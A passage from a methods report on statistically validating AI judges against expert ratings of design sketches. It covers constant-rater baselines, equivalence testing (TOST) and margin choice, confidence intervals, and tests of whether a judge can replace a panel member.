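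A constant rater can have a smaller error than a second expert, and a short calculation shows when. Suppose that two experts' scores are roughly normal with the same average, that both have a standard deviation of σ, and that they correlate at r. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is about 0.80 standard deviations. A constant rater that always gives the experts' average score therefore has an error of

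0.80 × σ

The difference between the two experts' scores has a variance of σ² + σ² − 2rσ², which is 2(1 − r)σ². The second expert's error is therefore

0.80 × σ × √(2(1 − r))

Dividing the first error by the second gives

constant rater's error / second expert's error = 1 / √(2(1 − r))

This ratio is below 1 whenever r is below 0.5, because a second expert adds personal quirks to the comparison and a constant rater has none. If the experts' ratings are uncorrelated, the second expert's error is √2, or 1.41, times the constant rater's. Weather forecasters know the same effect, though they measure it with squared errors. A useful weather model has to have less error than both a forecast that repeats an earlier observation and one that gives the long-term average. According to *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024), the first ends up with √2 times the error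 of the second.

For the creativity of milk frothers, the experts' error was 1.26 and their agreement about 0.24. The constant rater's error would then be 1.26/√1.52, or about 1.02. The lowest error for any AI judge in the first run was 1.08, for the o3 judge against Expert 2. Edwards and colleagues correctly describe results like this one as exceeding the agreement between experts, but a rater that ignored the sketches would probably have done so too.

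The 1.02 is this report's estimate from the published results, as the study did not test a constant rater. The estimate assumes that the experts' scores are roughly normal, with equal averages and equal spreads. The assumption of normality seems reasonable, because it predicts an error of 1.29 between the experts, close to the actual 1.26. Rounding to whole scores could move the estimate by about 0.04 either way. Setting the constant rater's score also requires the experts' average, which takes a few expert ratings to estimate.

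The assumption of equal spread can be checked from the published tables. For any two raters, the sum of their variances can be calculated from kappa, the mean difference and the limits of agreement. The sums for the three pairs formed by two experts and one judge then give each rater's variance. The resulting standard deviations are about 1.37 for Expert 1, 1.25 for Expert 2 and 0.96 for the o3 judge.

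| | o3 judge's error | Constant rater's error (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity, against Expert 1 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Creativity, against Expert 2 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Phone-holder uniqueness, against Expert 1 | 1.41 | 0.8 |
| Phone-holder uniqueness, against Expert 2 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

The o3 judge has a lower error than the control only in the last row. That lower error is evidence of skill, and the rank correlation of 0.55 is consistent with it. On creativity, the judge's rank correlation with Expert 2 was 0.26, so its ratings did reflect something about the sketches, but this isn't visible in its error. At a correlation that low, even an unbiased judge with the ideal spread would only reduce the error from 1.00 to about 0.96.

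Physics essays provide a more extreme case. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, averaged the marks of five AI models on 55 scripts and compared them with the average of five human markers. After the models had seen marked example essays, the error fell from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2. Two human markers differed by 6.8 on average, so the AI average looked twice as good as a single human marker, but its rank correlation with the human average was 0.03. Part of the gap between 3.2 and 6.8 arises because the average of five markers is steadier than any one of them. By the same approximation as before, giving every script the average mark would have produced an error of only about 2.3. The human markers hardly agreed on the order either, with a rank correlation of 0.05, so there was little consistent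 ranking for any judge to match.

Real judges rarely give the same score every time, but many avoid the ends of the scale, which lowers their error for the same reason. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked models to score patients' drawings of clocks from 0 to 5. GPT-5 came within one point of the reference score 92% of the time, yet it gave the top score to only 22 of the 100 drawings that deserved it. In engineering design, *TO-Agents* (2026) reports that its AI judge tended to give middling scores to structures that human reviewers rated poor.

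A constant rater, which gives every design the same score, is easy to add to a results table. Its error and limits of agreement should appear next to the expert baseline, and an AI judge should do better than the constant rater on both measures before anyone treats the judge's low error as a sign of skill.

### What chance scores on top-set overlap

Top-set overlap needs a control too, because two raters who choose at random will still share some designs. Suppose the expert's top set contains a fraction e of all designs and the judge's a fraction m, and that the two choices are unrelated. On average a fraction e × m of the designs is in both sets, so for a large number of designs

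J = em / (e + m − em)

Without ties, both sets have the same size f, and the formula reduces to f / (2 − f). The area under that curve from 0 to 1 is

∫ f / (2 − f) df = 2 ln 2 − 1 ≈ 0.39

A random rater therefore gets about 0.39, not 0.

Ties raise this level because they make the judge's set larger than the expert's, and J increases with m. The constant rater is the limiting case: all its scores tie, so m is always 1, J equals e and the area is 0.5. This rater would pass the study's test on creativity, where the expert baseline is 0.58 and a judge passes if it reaches 80% of that, or 0.46.

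In the same results, Trained Novice 1 scored 0.56 despite a rank correlation of −0.02 with Expert 1, and Trained Novice 3 scored 0.57 with a correlation of −0.05. Ties in the judge's scores can't fully explain this, since by the calculation above they raise an unrelated rater's score to 0.5 at most. Most likely, the area was computed over the nominal cutoffs (5%, 10%, 15% and so on) instead of the actual sizes of the expert's sets. The expert's ties would then also raise the score, because a large set would be counted at a small cutoff.

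A rough calculation supports this. It assumes bell-shaped scores with an average of 3 for the expert, and a novice who scores 0.9 points higher on average, as Trained Novice 1 did. Asking for the top 5% then returns about 14% of the designs from the expert and 31% from the novice. Asking for the top 40% returns 64% and 88%, and sets that large overlap heavily regardless of whether the raters agree. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, the area over the nominal cutoffs is between 0.55 and 0.58, depending on how it is summed. The novice's 0.56 is what chance would produce, and the experts' own 0.58 is barely better.

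Researchers can find the chance level without these assumptions by shuffling the judge's scores among the designs, recomputing the AUC, and repeating this about a thousand times. The average of the shuffled AUCs is the chance level for these score distributions and this tie rule. A judge's AUC indicates agreement only if it is clearly above that level.

### Confidence intervals

These measures all vary with the sample of designs, so each needs a confidence interval. The noisy judge's rank correlation of 0.71, based on ten designs, has a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.93. A quick approximation for rank correlations, which Yeadon and colleagues used, is to convert ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert both ends back.

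The intervals can be wide even in a real study. With 134 phone holders, the o3 judge's rank correlation of 0.55 with Expert 2 has an interval of about 0.42 to 0.66. That range includes both the expert baseline of 0.57 and the pass mark of 0.46, so the judge may be as good as an expert or may fall below the pass mark. The intervals are narrower for the milk frothers, which number about 875. The o3 judge's creativity error of 1.08 has an interval of about 1.02 to 1.14, which is entirely below the experts' 1.26, but its lower end only reaches the constant rater's estimated error.

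Bootstrapping works for all the measures and needs no formula:

1. Draw as many designs as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some designs appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the raters' scores for a design together.
2. Compute the measure for the judge, for the pair of experts and for the constant rater on this new sample.
3. Record the judge's result and its difference from the other two.
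4. Repeat the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded values is the confidence interval.

Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 resamples, and *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual language models, used 5,000. The interval for the difference between judge and experts is usually the most informative, because they rated the same designs and an unusual sample affects both. If that interval includes zero, the data don't show which is better.

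A bootstrap that resamples single sketches treats them as independent, which they aren't if one student drew six or seven of them. Resampling students, each with all their sketches, avoids intervals that are too narrow. Neither method measures how the results would change with other experts or another run of the judge, which requires more experts and more runs.

### Matching the measure to the use

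Edwards and colleagues consider rank correlation more important than absolute scores when a judge only ranks designs for people to review. If only the best designs count, the overlap between the top sets matters most. The table extends this to the three meanings of "replace".

| Measure | Replace one expert on a panel | Replace the whole panel | Sort designs before experts see them |
|---|---|---|---|
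| Mean absolute error | Useful next to the constant rater's error | Needed, next to the constant rater's error | Not needed |
| Mean difference | Needed, because a bias shifts the panel's average | Needed, because nothing dilutes the bias | Not needed |
| Limits of agreement | Useful | Needed, to show how wrong a single score can be | Not needed |
| Kappa or absolute-agreement ICC | Needed | Needed | Misleading, because a harmless bias lowers it |
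| Spearman rank correlation | Needed, to rule out a near-constant judge | Needed | Needed if experts review the designs in ranked order |
| Top-set overlap | Useful if the panel picks winners | Needed if the scores pick winners | Needed, next to its chance level |

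## Testing whether average ratings are equivalent

An AI judge that on average scores designs higher or lower than an expert will distort any result that depends on the level of the scores. The mean difference measures this shift, but its value depends partly on which designs are in the test set. An equivalence test accounts for that uncertainty. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference is too large to ignore, so researchers can claim equivalence only with strong evidence that the difference is small enough to ignore.

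### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show equality

An ordinary significance test has the opposite null hypothesis, that the true mean difference is zero. A p-value above 0.05 means the data are compatible with a difference of zero, but they may also be compatible with a difference of a full point.

Suppose the differences between an expert's scores and a judge's have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the creativity ratings in the sketch-rating study. If the judge scores eight designs one point too high on average, the test gives a p-value of 0.10, which a careless author would report as "no difference". With 875 designs, an average error of only a tenth of a point gives a p-value just below 0.05. A researcher who counts non-significance as success is therefore most likely to succeed with very few designs. Even the study's two experts differ significantly on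 creativity (p = 0.001), although their averages are only 0.20 points apart.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of them drew that conclusion from a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give the example of two small groups whose heart rates are compared, with a p-value of 0.28. The difference isn't significant, but the data also can't rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute, so the result is inconclusive.

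### The two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test is TOST, short for two one-sided tests. Equivalence testing comes from pharmacokinetics, where researchers may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher first chooses a margin, Δ, which is the largest difference that will count as negligible. If δ is the true mean difference, expert minus judge, the two null hypotheses are:

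- δ ≤ −Δ (the judge scores too high by at least the margin)
- δ ≥ Δ (the judge scores too low by at least the margin)

Each has its own t statistic. Because the expert and the judge rate the same designs, both statistics use the difference between the two scores for each design:

t₁ = (d + Δ) / SE

t₂ = (d − Δ) / SE

SE = SD / √n

Here d is the observed mean difference, SD is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of designs and SE is the standard error. At the usual 5% level and with many designs, the researcher rejects the first hypothesis if t₁ is at least 1.65 and the second if t₂ is at most −1.65. The judge passes only if the researcher rejects both, so the researcher need only report the larger p-value.

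The risk of a false pass is still at most 5% when both tests are run at 5%. The true difference can't be above Δ and below −Δ at once, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true, and a false pass requires rejecting that one.

A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. Rearranging t₁ ≥ 1.65 gives d − 1.65 × SE ≥ −Δ, so the lower end of the interval must be no lower than −Δ. Likewise, the condition on t₂ means that the upper end must be no higher than Δ. The judge therefore passes if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter. It requires the 95% interval to lie inside the margin, which lowers the risk of a false pass to 2.5%.

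### Different or not, equivalent or not

A difference test and an equivalence test on the same data can give four combinations of results. The sketch-rating study by Edwards and colleagues has an example of each, though one requires a narrower margin than the study used. The 90% intervals were calculated from the published results.

| Different from zero? | Equivalent? | Example | Interval | Margin |
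|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Text judge and Expert 2, uniqueness of phone holders | −0.30 to 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Yes | Yes | o3 judge and Expert 2, creativity of milk frothers | −0.44 to −0.28 | 1.0 |
| Yes | No | Judge without examples and Expert 2, creativity of milk frothers | −1.76 to −1.60 | 1.0 |
| No | No | Text judge and Expert 2, uniqueness of phone holders | −0.30 to 0.06 | 0.25 |

A result that is both different and equivalent means that the difference is real but small enough to ignore, which is common in large samples. A result that is neither is inconclusive, and the remedy is to rate more designs. The first and last rows use the same data, so whether that judge counts as equivalent depends entirely on the margin.

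### Three rows of the creativity table

Edwards and colleagues report only whether each rater passed the equivalence test, but their limits of agreement are enough to reconstruct the test. For Trained Novice 1 against Expert 1, the limits are 3.57 points either side of the mean difference, so the standard deviation of the differences is 3.57/1.96, or 1.82. Dividing that by the square root of 875, the approximate number of designs, gives a standard error of 0.062.

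| | o3 judge and Expert 2 | Trained Novice 1 and Expert 1 | Text judge and Expert 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | −0.36 | −0.88 | −1.02 |
| Standard error | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| 90% interval | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.98 to −0.78 | −1.11 to −0.93 |
| t₁ at a margin of 1.0 | 13.9 | 1.95 | −0.4 |
| Equivalent at 1.0? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equivalent at 0.4? | No | No | No |
| Rank correlation | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.14 |

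All three raters score higher than the expert, so only t₁ is in doubt. The o3 judge passes easily at the study's margin of 1.0. At a margin of 0.4, its t₁ drops to 0.9 and it fails, because a true difference of more than 0.4 is still plausible.

The novice passes the equivalence test with a margin of 1.0 and the text judge fails, although the text judge is closer to Expert 1 on every other measure. The text judge's ranking of the designs is slightly closer to the expert's, while the novice's ranking is unrelated to it. The text judge's average error is also smaller, at 1.49 points compared with 1.62 for the novice. The two get different test results only because their averages, which are 0.14 points apart, fall on opposite sides of the margin.

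The test compares only averages. Randomly shuffling the novice's scores among the 875 sketches would leave the mean difference at exactly −0.88. It would change the standard deviation of the differences, and so the width of the interval, but with this many sketches the interval would still be narrow.

A rater that gives every design the same score can pass the equivalence test at a margin of 1.0 against any expert in the study, on any criterion. Each expert's average is within half a point of some whole number. If the rater gives that number to all 875 designs, the mean difference is at most 0.5, and the interval extends less than 0.1 beyond it.

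Drug trials have a similar weakness. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial too insensitive to detect real differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This raises the risk of a false pass in an equivalence trial, but not in a trial meant to show that one drug is better. The best protection is to add a placebo group, since a sound trial should show that the established drug works better than the placebo. In a rating study, the constant rater can serve as the placebo. If it also passes the equivalence test, the judge's pass shows only that the judge's average is right.

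### Ways to set the margin

The most defensible margin comes from what a difference would do in practice. Suppose that a team develops every design that scores 5 or 6, and that the experts' scores are roughly normal with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.3. About 12% of the designs then qualify. With a judge that has the same spread but scores higher on average, more of them do:

| Judge's average above the experts' | Share of designs that qualify |
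|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1.0 | 35% |

If the team can develop at most 16% of its designs, its margin is 0.2. A judge that scores a full point too high would nearly triple the workload.

Other uses lead to other margins. If the judge takes one of three seats on a panel, its bias shifts the panel's average by a third as much, so a team that can tolerate a shift of 0.1 can set the judge's margin at 0.3. If researchers compare two groups of designs and the same judge rates both, a constant bias cancels out. But if experts rated one group last year and the judge rates the other this year, the o3 judge's bias of 0.36 points would look like a real difference in creativity. The margin then has to be well below the smallest difference the researchers care about. Tomek and colleagues use this reasoning in an example about muscle fatigue, where they suggest a margin of 0.1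 pH units because a change of about 0.3 could explain the loss of force.

It may also be possible to set the margin by asking people what difference matters to them. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) sets a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". Design researchers could show experts pairs of sketch collections to find out how far apart the average ratings must be before the experts consistently prefer one collection. The European Medicines Agency would treat that figure as an upper limit for the margin, because a difference that is safe to ignore should be smaller than the smallest one people notice.

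Margins can also come from variation among the experts themselves. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) considers a panel in which a model replaces one person. It compares agreement within the mixed panel with agreement among people, and derives the margin from how much agreement varies between human groups. The margin and the tested difference are therefore the same kind of quantity. However, inconsistent experts widen the margin, which makes the test easier to pass.

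When neither approach is possible, researchers use conventional limits. Regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average absorption lies between 0.80 and 1.25. In automated scoring, a common limit for the mean difference is 0.15 standard deviations, according to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on measuring the reliability of model ratings. Another rule of thumb allows half a standard deviation. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) considered that rule, which would have allowed 0.44 points on its five-point scale, but chose a stricter margin of 0.25. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) fixed a margin of 0.30 in advance, also on a five-point scale. These two margins are about 6% and 8% of the scale's range, while a margin of 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 6 is 20%.

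### Is one point a reasonable margin?

Edwards and colleagues justify their margin of one point by noting that the experts' scores for a single design typically differ by about that much, with an average gap of 1.08 points across the criteria. They add that the scale consists of whole numbers, so a fractional margin would suggest more precision than the ratings have.

The figure of 1.08 describes gaps between scores on single designs, but the test compares averages across designs. In those averages, one expert's higher scores on some designs offset lower scores on others. On creativity, the experts' scores for the same design differ by 1.26 points on average, but their overall averages differ by only 0.20. The difference between averages can never be larger than the average gap on single designs and is usually much smaller, so a margin based on that gap will nearly always be too generous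 for a test of averages.

The argument that scores are whole numbers has the same flaw. An average over 875 designs can be fractional, and its standard error here is about 0.05 points. The study could measure mean differences to within a tenth of a point, so a margin of 0.3 or 0.4 would not have implied false precision.

The choice of margin greatly affects how many comparisons pass. The first run for creativity had 16 comparisons, with five AI judges and three novices each compared with two experts. The table shows how many would have passed at other margins, using intervals reconstructed as before. The experts' standard deviation is taken as 1.31, the typical value estimated from the published tables.

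| Margin | Basis | Comparisons that pass | Do the two experts pass with each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Experts' typical gap on single designs | 13 of 16 | Yes |
| 0.66 | Half a standard deviation | 3, with 3 more too close to call | Yes |
| 0.38 | 0.30 on a five-point scale, stretched to six points | 0 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.15 standard deviations | 0 | No |

With an equivalence margin of 1.0, almost everyone passes the test, while with a margin of 0.20 even the experts fail, because their interval (0.11 to 0.29) extends above it. A margin of 0.38 separates the experts from everyone else, but choosing it for that reason would mean fitting the margin to the result.

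One result supports the wider margin by showing that experts can differ by nearly a point. The two baseline experts' average ratings for the uniqueness of phone holders are 0.81 points apart. However, the third expert's average is almost identical to Expert 2's, which suggests that Expert 1 is unusually strict. A gap caused by one strict expert only weakly justifies accepting an equally large bias in an AI judge, and is a reason to recruit more experts instead.

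### Setting the margin after seeing the data

The text judge failed because its interval extends to −1.11. A researcher who then decided that 1.2 points is negligible could declare it equivalent. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, consider the extreme case, in which a researcher always sets the margin just beyond the end of the interval. Every rater then passes, however bad, and the 5% limit on false passes no longer holds.

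According to Campbell and Gustafson, the test's validity depends on choosing the margin independently of the data, and setting it in advance mainly makes that independence credible. They describe a trial of inhaled insulin whose sponsor had set no margin for non-inferiority. The US drug regulator, the FDA, still accepted a claim of non-inferiority because a standard margin of 0.4 percentage points for blood sugar already existed and the interval ended at 0.3. A margin set in advance can still be unreasonable. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met a margin that their researchers had set beforehand, but the FDA's advisers judged it too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly over concerns about liver damage.

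The margin of 1.0 in the sketch-rating study is between these cases. It is a round number and wasn't fitted to any judge's result, but it is based on expert scores that are also used in every comparison with the judges.

Researchers who can't justify a margin can instead report the smallest margin at which the judge would pass. This is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, which is 0.44 for the o3 judge against Expert 2, 0.98 for the novice and 1.11 for the text judge. Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that this number is more useful than a pass or fail. It is an upper bound on the size of the true difference that holds with 95% probability, so readers can work out the worst plausible consequence for their own purposes. For example, a team could use the o3 judge if it can tolerate a bias of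 0.5, but not if its limit is 0.3.

If the number is presented as a passed test, critics are right to object that a test at this margin passes by construction and that an identical repeat of the study would fail at the same margin about half the time. These objections don't apply if the number is presented as a bound. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) rightly calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and says explicitly that they aren't declarations of equivalence. Researchers still have to fix the confidence level beforehand, because the guarantee no longer holds if they try several levels and report the most convenient bound.

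### How many designs the test needs

If the true mean difference is zero, the number of designs needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (SD / Δ)²

The first number comes from the 5% level, and the second from the 20% risk of missing a true equivalence, which is split between the two ends of the margin. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a margin of 0.3, n is 8.57 × 25, or about 214. Lakens's table for two separate groups gives the same figure once it is halved for paired ratings. Halving the margin quadruples the number of designs needed. A margin of 1.0 is so undemanding that about 20 designs would be enough.

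The formula usually underestimates the number of designs needed because it assumes the judge has no bias, which is true of few judges. If the judge's true bias is 0.1 points, only 0.2 points remain before the margin of 0.3, and the number of designs needed rises to about 350. With this standard deviation, a study with fewer than about 70 designs could never pass at that margin, even if the observed averages were identical, because the confidence interval would extend past the margin.

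Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no better basis for choosing a margin use the smallest difference their sample can reliably exclude. The European Medicines Agency rejects this in drug trials and tells researchers to admit that they can't meet the expected standard for demonstrating equivalence. The stricter advice seems right for AI judges, since more designs are usually available. In the sketch-rating study, 875 milk frothers were enough to test a margin of about 0.15, and 134 phone holders were enough for about 0.3.

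### Ordinal scores

An average rating is meaningful only if the steps on the scale are about equally large, which nobody has shown for creativity scores. The t test is less of a concern because, with hundreds of designs, the mean difference is close to normally distributed even though each score can take only six values.

An alternative measure uses only the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen score from one rater is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other, counting ties as half. This probability is 0.5 if neither rater tends to score higher. The researcher sets a margin around 0.5, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and tests whether the probability lies inside it. The online calculator by Tomek and colleagues includes a version of this test for paired data, the Brunner–Munzel test.

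Edwards and colleagues report a related statistic, Cliff's delta, which converts directly into this probability. For creativity, the probability that Expert 2 scores higher than Expert 1 is about 0.55. The probability that the o3 judge scores higher is 0.59 to 0.63 against Expert 2 and 0.64 to 0.67 against Expert 1, depending on the run. The judge is therefore further from either expert than the experts are from each other. The averages showed the same, so this conclusion doesn't depend on assuming that the steps of the rating scale are equal.

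Kishore also recommends reporting the distribution of scores, particularly when many are at the ends of a short scale. A judge can match an expert's average while giving too many 1s and 6s, and a bar chart of both raters' scores would show this.

### Many designs, but only two experts

The standard error in TOST shrinks as the number of designs grows, so it reflects how much the result might change with other designs of the same kind, but not with other experts. For creativity, the o3 judge's interval is −0.44 to −0.28 against Expert 2 and −0.65 to −0.49 against Expert 1, and the two intervals don't overlap. For the uniqueness of phone holders, the same judge passes the test against Expert 2, with a difference of 0.38, but fails against Expert 1, with a difference of 1.19.

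A rough calculation shows what the study can say about experts in general. It treats the two experts as a random sample and uses each expert's mean difference as a single observation:

1. The observations for creativity are −0.57 and −0.36, with an average of −0.465.
2. Their standard deviation is 0.148, so the standard error is 0.148/√2, or 0.105.
3. With only two observations, the critical value of t rises from 1.65 to 6.31.
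4. The 90% interval is −0.465 ± 0.66, or about −1.13 to 0.20.

This interval extends beyond the margin of 1.0, so although the o3 judge is equivalent to each of these two experts at that margin, the data don't show that it is equivalent to other experts like them. Rating another 10,000 sketches would hardly narrow the interval, but adding a few experts would, mainly because the critical value falls quickly as the number of experts grows, reaching 2.13 with five.

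Kishore describes the same choice for models, which a researcher can treat as fixed or as a sample from a larger population. Treating them as fixed gives better figures but limits the claim to the models in the study. Either choice is legitimate if the report makes clear which claim it supports. A laboratory that wants a judge to imitate its own two experts can treat them as fixed, but a journal article that claims "expert equivalence" usually can't. If the claim concerns both experts, the judge has to pass against both, because counting a pass against either one would give it two chances to pass.

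The number of designs can also overstate the amount of independent data, because each student drew about six of the milk-frother sketches in the test set. If the differences for one student's sketches are correlated at just 0.1, the true standard error is about 23% larger than calculated. That wouldn't change the o3 judge's result, but it would move the end of Trained Novice 1's interval from −0.98 to just beyond −1.0, and the novice would fail. Even without that correlation, the novice's stricter 95% interval ends almost exactly at the margin.

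### When to test for non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test is one of the two one-sided tests in TOST. Its null hypothesis is that the judge is worse than an expert by at least the margin. The judge passes if the confidence interval excludes a deficit that large, no matter how much better than the expert it is.

A non-inferiority test requires a measure for which one direction is better, such as error or agreement. Differences in average ratings need an equivalence test instead, because scoring too high is as wrong as scoring too low. On creativity, the o3 judge's average error against Expert 2 is 1.08 points, and the error between the two experts is 1.26. With a margin of 0.1, the judge would fail an equivalence test because its error is 0.18 lower than the experts'. It would pass a non-inferiority test at the same margin, which is the more sensible outcome.

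Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue in *AltRA-Test* that when a model replaces a member of a panel, researchers may accept a small loss of agreement because the model costs much less than a person, and they have no reason to reject a model that increases agreement. An equivalence test is the better choice when researchers want to study the disagreement itself, for example how differently engineers and customers judge the same product, because a judge that raised agreement would remove the variation they want to measure.

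A non-inferiority test still needs the constant rater as a control. The constant rater's estimated error against Expert 2 on creativity is 1.00, so it would also pass the non-inferiority test on error. It can't pass this way on rank correlation or kappa, so those measures are a better basis for claiming that a judge is no worse than an expert.

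## Testing whether a judge can take an expert's seat on a panel

The tests described so far compare an AI judge with one expert at a time. If the judge is going to join a panel, its effect on the group matters more than its agreement with any single expert. A replacement test measures that effect by swapping one member's ratings for the judge's and checking whether the panel's ratings still agree with each other about as well as before.

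### How medicine swaps one reading for another

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a cheaper scan might take the place of the standard one and nothing shows which reading is right. Barnhart and Haber state the principle: two methods are interchangeable only if readings from different methods are as similar as repeated readings from the same method. The individual equivalence index turns this into a number:

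γ = average of (new − standard)² − average of (standard − standard)²

The first term compares a reader using the new method with another using the standard method, and the second compares two readers who both use the standard method. If γ is near zero, switching one reader to the new method adds little to their existing disagreement. Researchers fix a limit in advance and claim interchangeability only if the data rule out a γ above it. In *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, a study of children's hip X-rays, the upper confidence bound for the square root of γ had to be below 3 degrees.

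When readers choose between categories, the same test can use agreement rates. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* compares how often two readers agree when both use the standard MRI protocol with how often they agree when one uses a simplified protocol. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* tests AI software this way, comparing three physicians with a program that estimates children's bone age.

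*Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests* contrasts interchangeability with a weaker standard that requires performance to match across the patient population but not for each patient. An equivalence test of average ratings is similarly weak because it doesn't require the judge to match the experts on each design.

The index is less suitable for design ratings because design experts often agree so little. In the sketch-rating study, the average squared difference between the two experts' creativity ratings for milk frothers is about 2.64. It is about 1.98 between the o3 judge and Expert 2, so γ is −0.7 and the judge looks better than interchangeable. A constant rater that gave every sketch the experts' average score would do even better, with an average squared difference of about 1.57 and a γ of −1.1. As with the mean absolute error, a constant rater beats a second expert whenever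 the experts correlate below 0.5. A replacement test for design panels therefore needs a measure of agreement that a constant rater can't score well on.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha expresses the agreement of a whole panel as one number. It works with any number of raters, copes with missing ratings, and can handle categories, ranks or scores, depending on how the researcher defines disagreement. The formula is

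α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For scores on a scale, the observed disagreement Dₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same design. The disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, regardless of design. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A negative value means the raters disagree systematically.

Suppose three experts rate four designs, and a constant rater then takes Expert 3's seat.

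| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Constant rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Design B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Design C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Design D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For the three experts, Dₒ is 1.00 and Dₑ is 3.32, so alpha is 1 − 1.00/3.32, or 0.70. With the constant rater in the third seat, Dₒ rises to 1.50, Dₑ falls to 2.59, and alpha drops to 0.42.

With two raters and many designs, alpha is nearly equal to the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement. The experts' intraclass correlations in the sketch-rating study, such as 0.24 for creativity and 0.60 for usefulness, therefore approximate alpha.

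### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, pit the judge against each panel member in turn. The procedure for ratings on a scale is:

1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each design, measure how far the judge's score is from the remaining experts' scores, using the root mean squared difference. Do the same for the expert who was left out.
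3. Work out the share of designs on which the judge is at least as close as the expert, and the share on which the expert is at least as close as the judge. These are the advantage probabilities. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract a cost penalty from the expert's share, and use a paired t test to check whether the judge's share is larger than what remains.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

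The penalty reflects the lower cost of a model compared with human raters. Calderon and colleagues recommend a penalty of 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose that on 200 designs the judge is closer to the other experts 60 times, the left-out expert is closer 76 times, and they tie 64 times. The judge's advantage probability is 0.62 and the expert's is 0.70. The penalty lowers the expert's figure to 0.50, and the t test gives a p-value of 0.02. If the results are the same for all three experts, the judge beats all of them and passes, even though it represented the panel slightly less well than each expert did. With the same percentages on 100 designs, the p-value is 0.07, so the judge beats none of the experts.

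The size of the penalty can therefore decide the result. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets. With a penalty below 0.05, every model failed on all but one dataset, and above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset.

A model that gives every item the same score can also pass the test. In one dataset of rated summaries, the human raters gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gave that score would pass, because it would tie with the humans on most items. Their remedy is to give more weight to items with rare scores.

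Design scores are rarely so lopsided, but low agreement among experts creates the same problem. Let h be the left-out expert's score and m the average of the other two experts' scores, both measured from the overall average. The constant rater is closer when |m| < |h − m|, which is the same as h × (h − 2m) > 0. If the scores are roughly normal and the experts correlate at r, the probability of this is

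P = 1/2 + arcsin(q) / π, where q = (1 − 2r) / √(3 − 2r)

For creativity, the experts' ratings correlate at r = 0.24, which gives P = 0.61, so the constant rater is usually closer to the other experts than a real expert is. With the recommended penalty of 0.2 and enough designs, the constant rater would pass the test whenever the experts' ratings correlate below about 0.7, as they do on every milk-frother criterion. Researchers who use this test on design ratings should also run it on the constant rater.

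The 2025 paper tested models from the period of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so its results are limited evidence about current judges. But they show why each criterion needs its own test. Students had scored photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma. On these photographs, all the models that could read images passed the test for colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

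### The Statistical Turing Test

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* sets a different standard, that the model should be indistinguishable from a human member of the panel. The procedure, which the paper calls a Statistical Turing Test, has four steps:

1. Compute alpha for the human panel.
2. Replace one person's ratings with the model's and compute alpha again. Repeat this for every member and average the results.
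3. Repeat both calculations on many random samples of the items, using the same samples for the human and mixed panels.
4. Use TOST to check whether the two average alphas are equivalent.

The margin is a fixed fraction, such as half, of the difference between this panel's alpha and the alpha of a second group of people who rated the same items.

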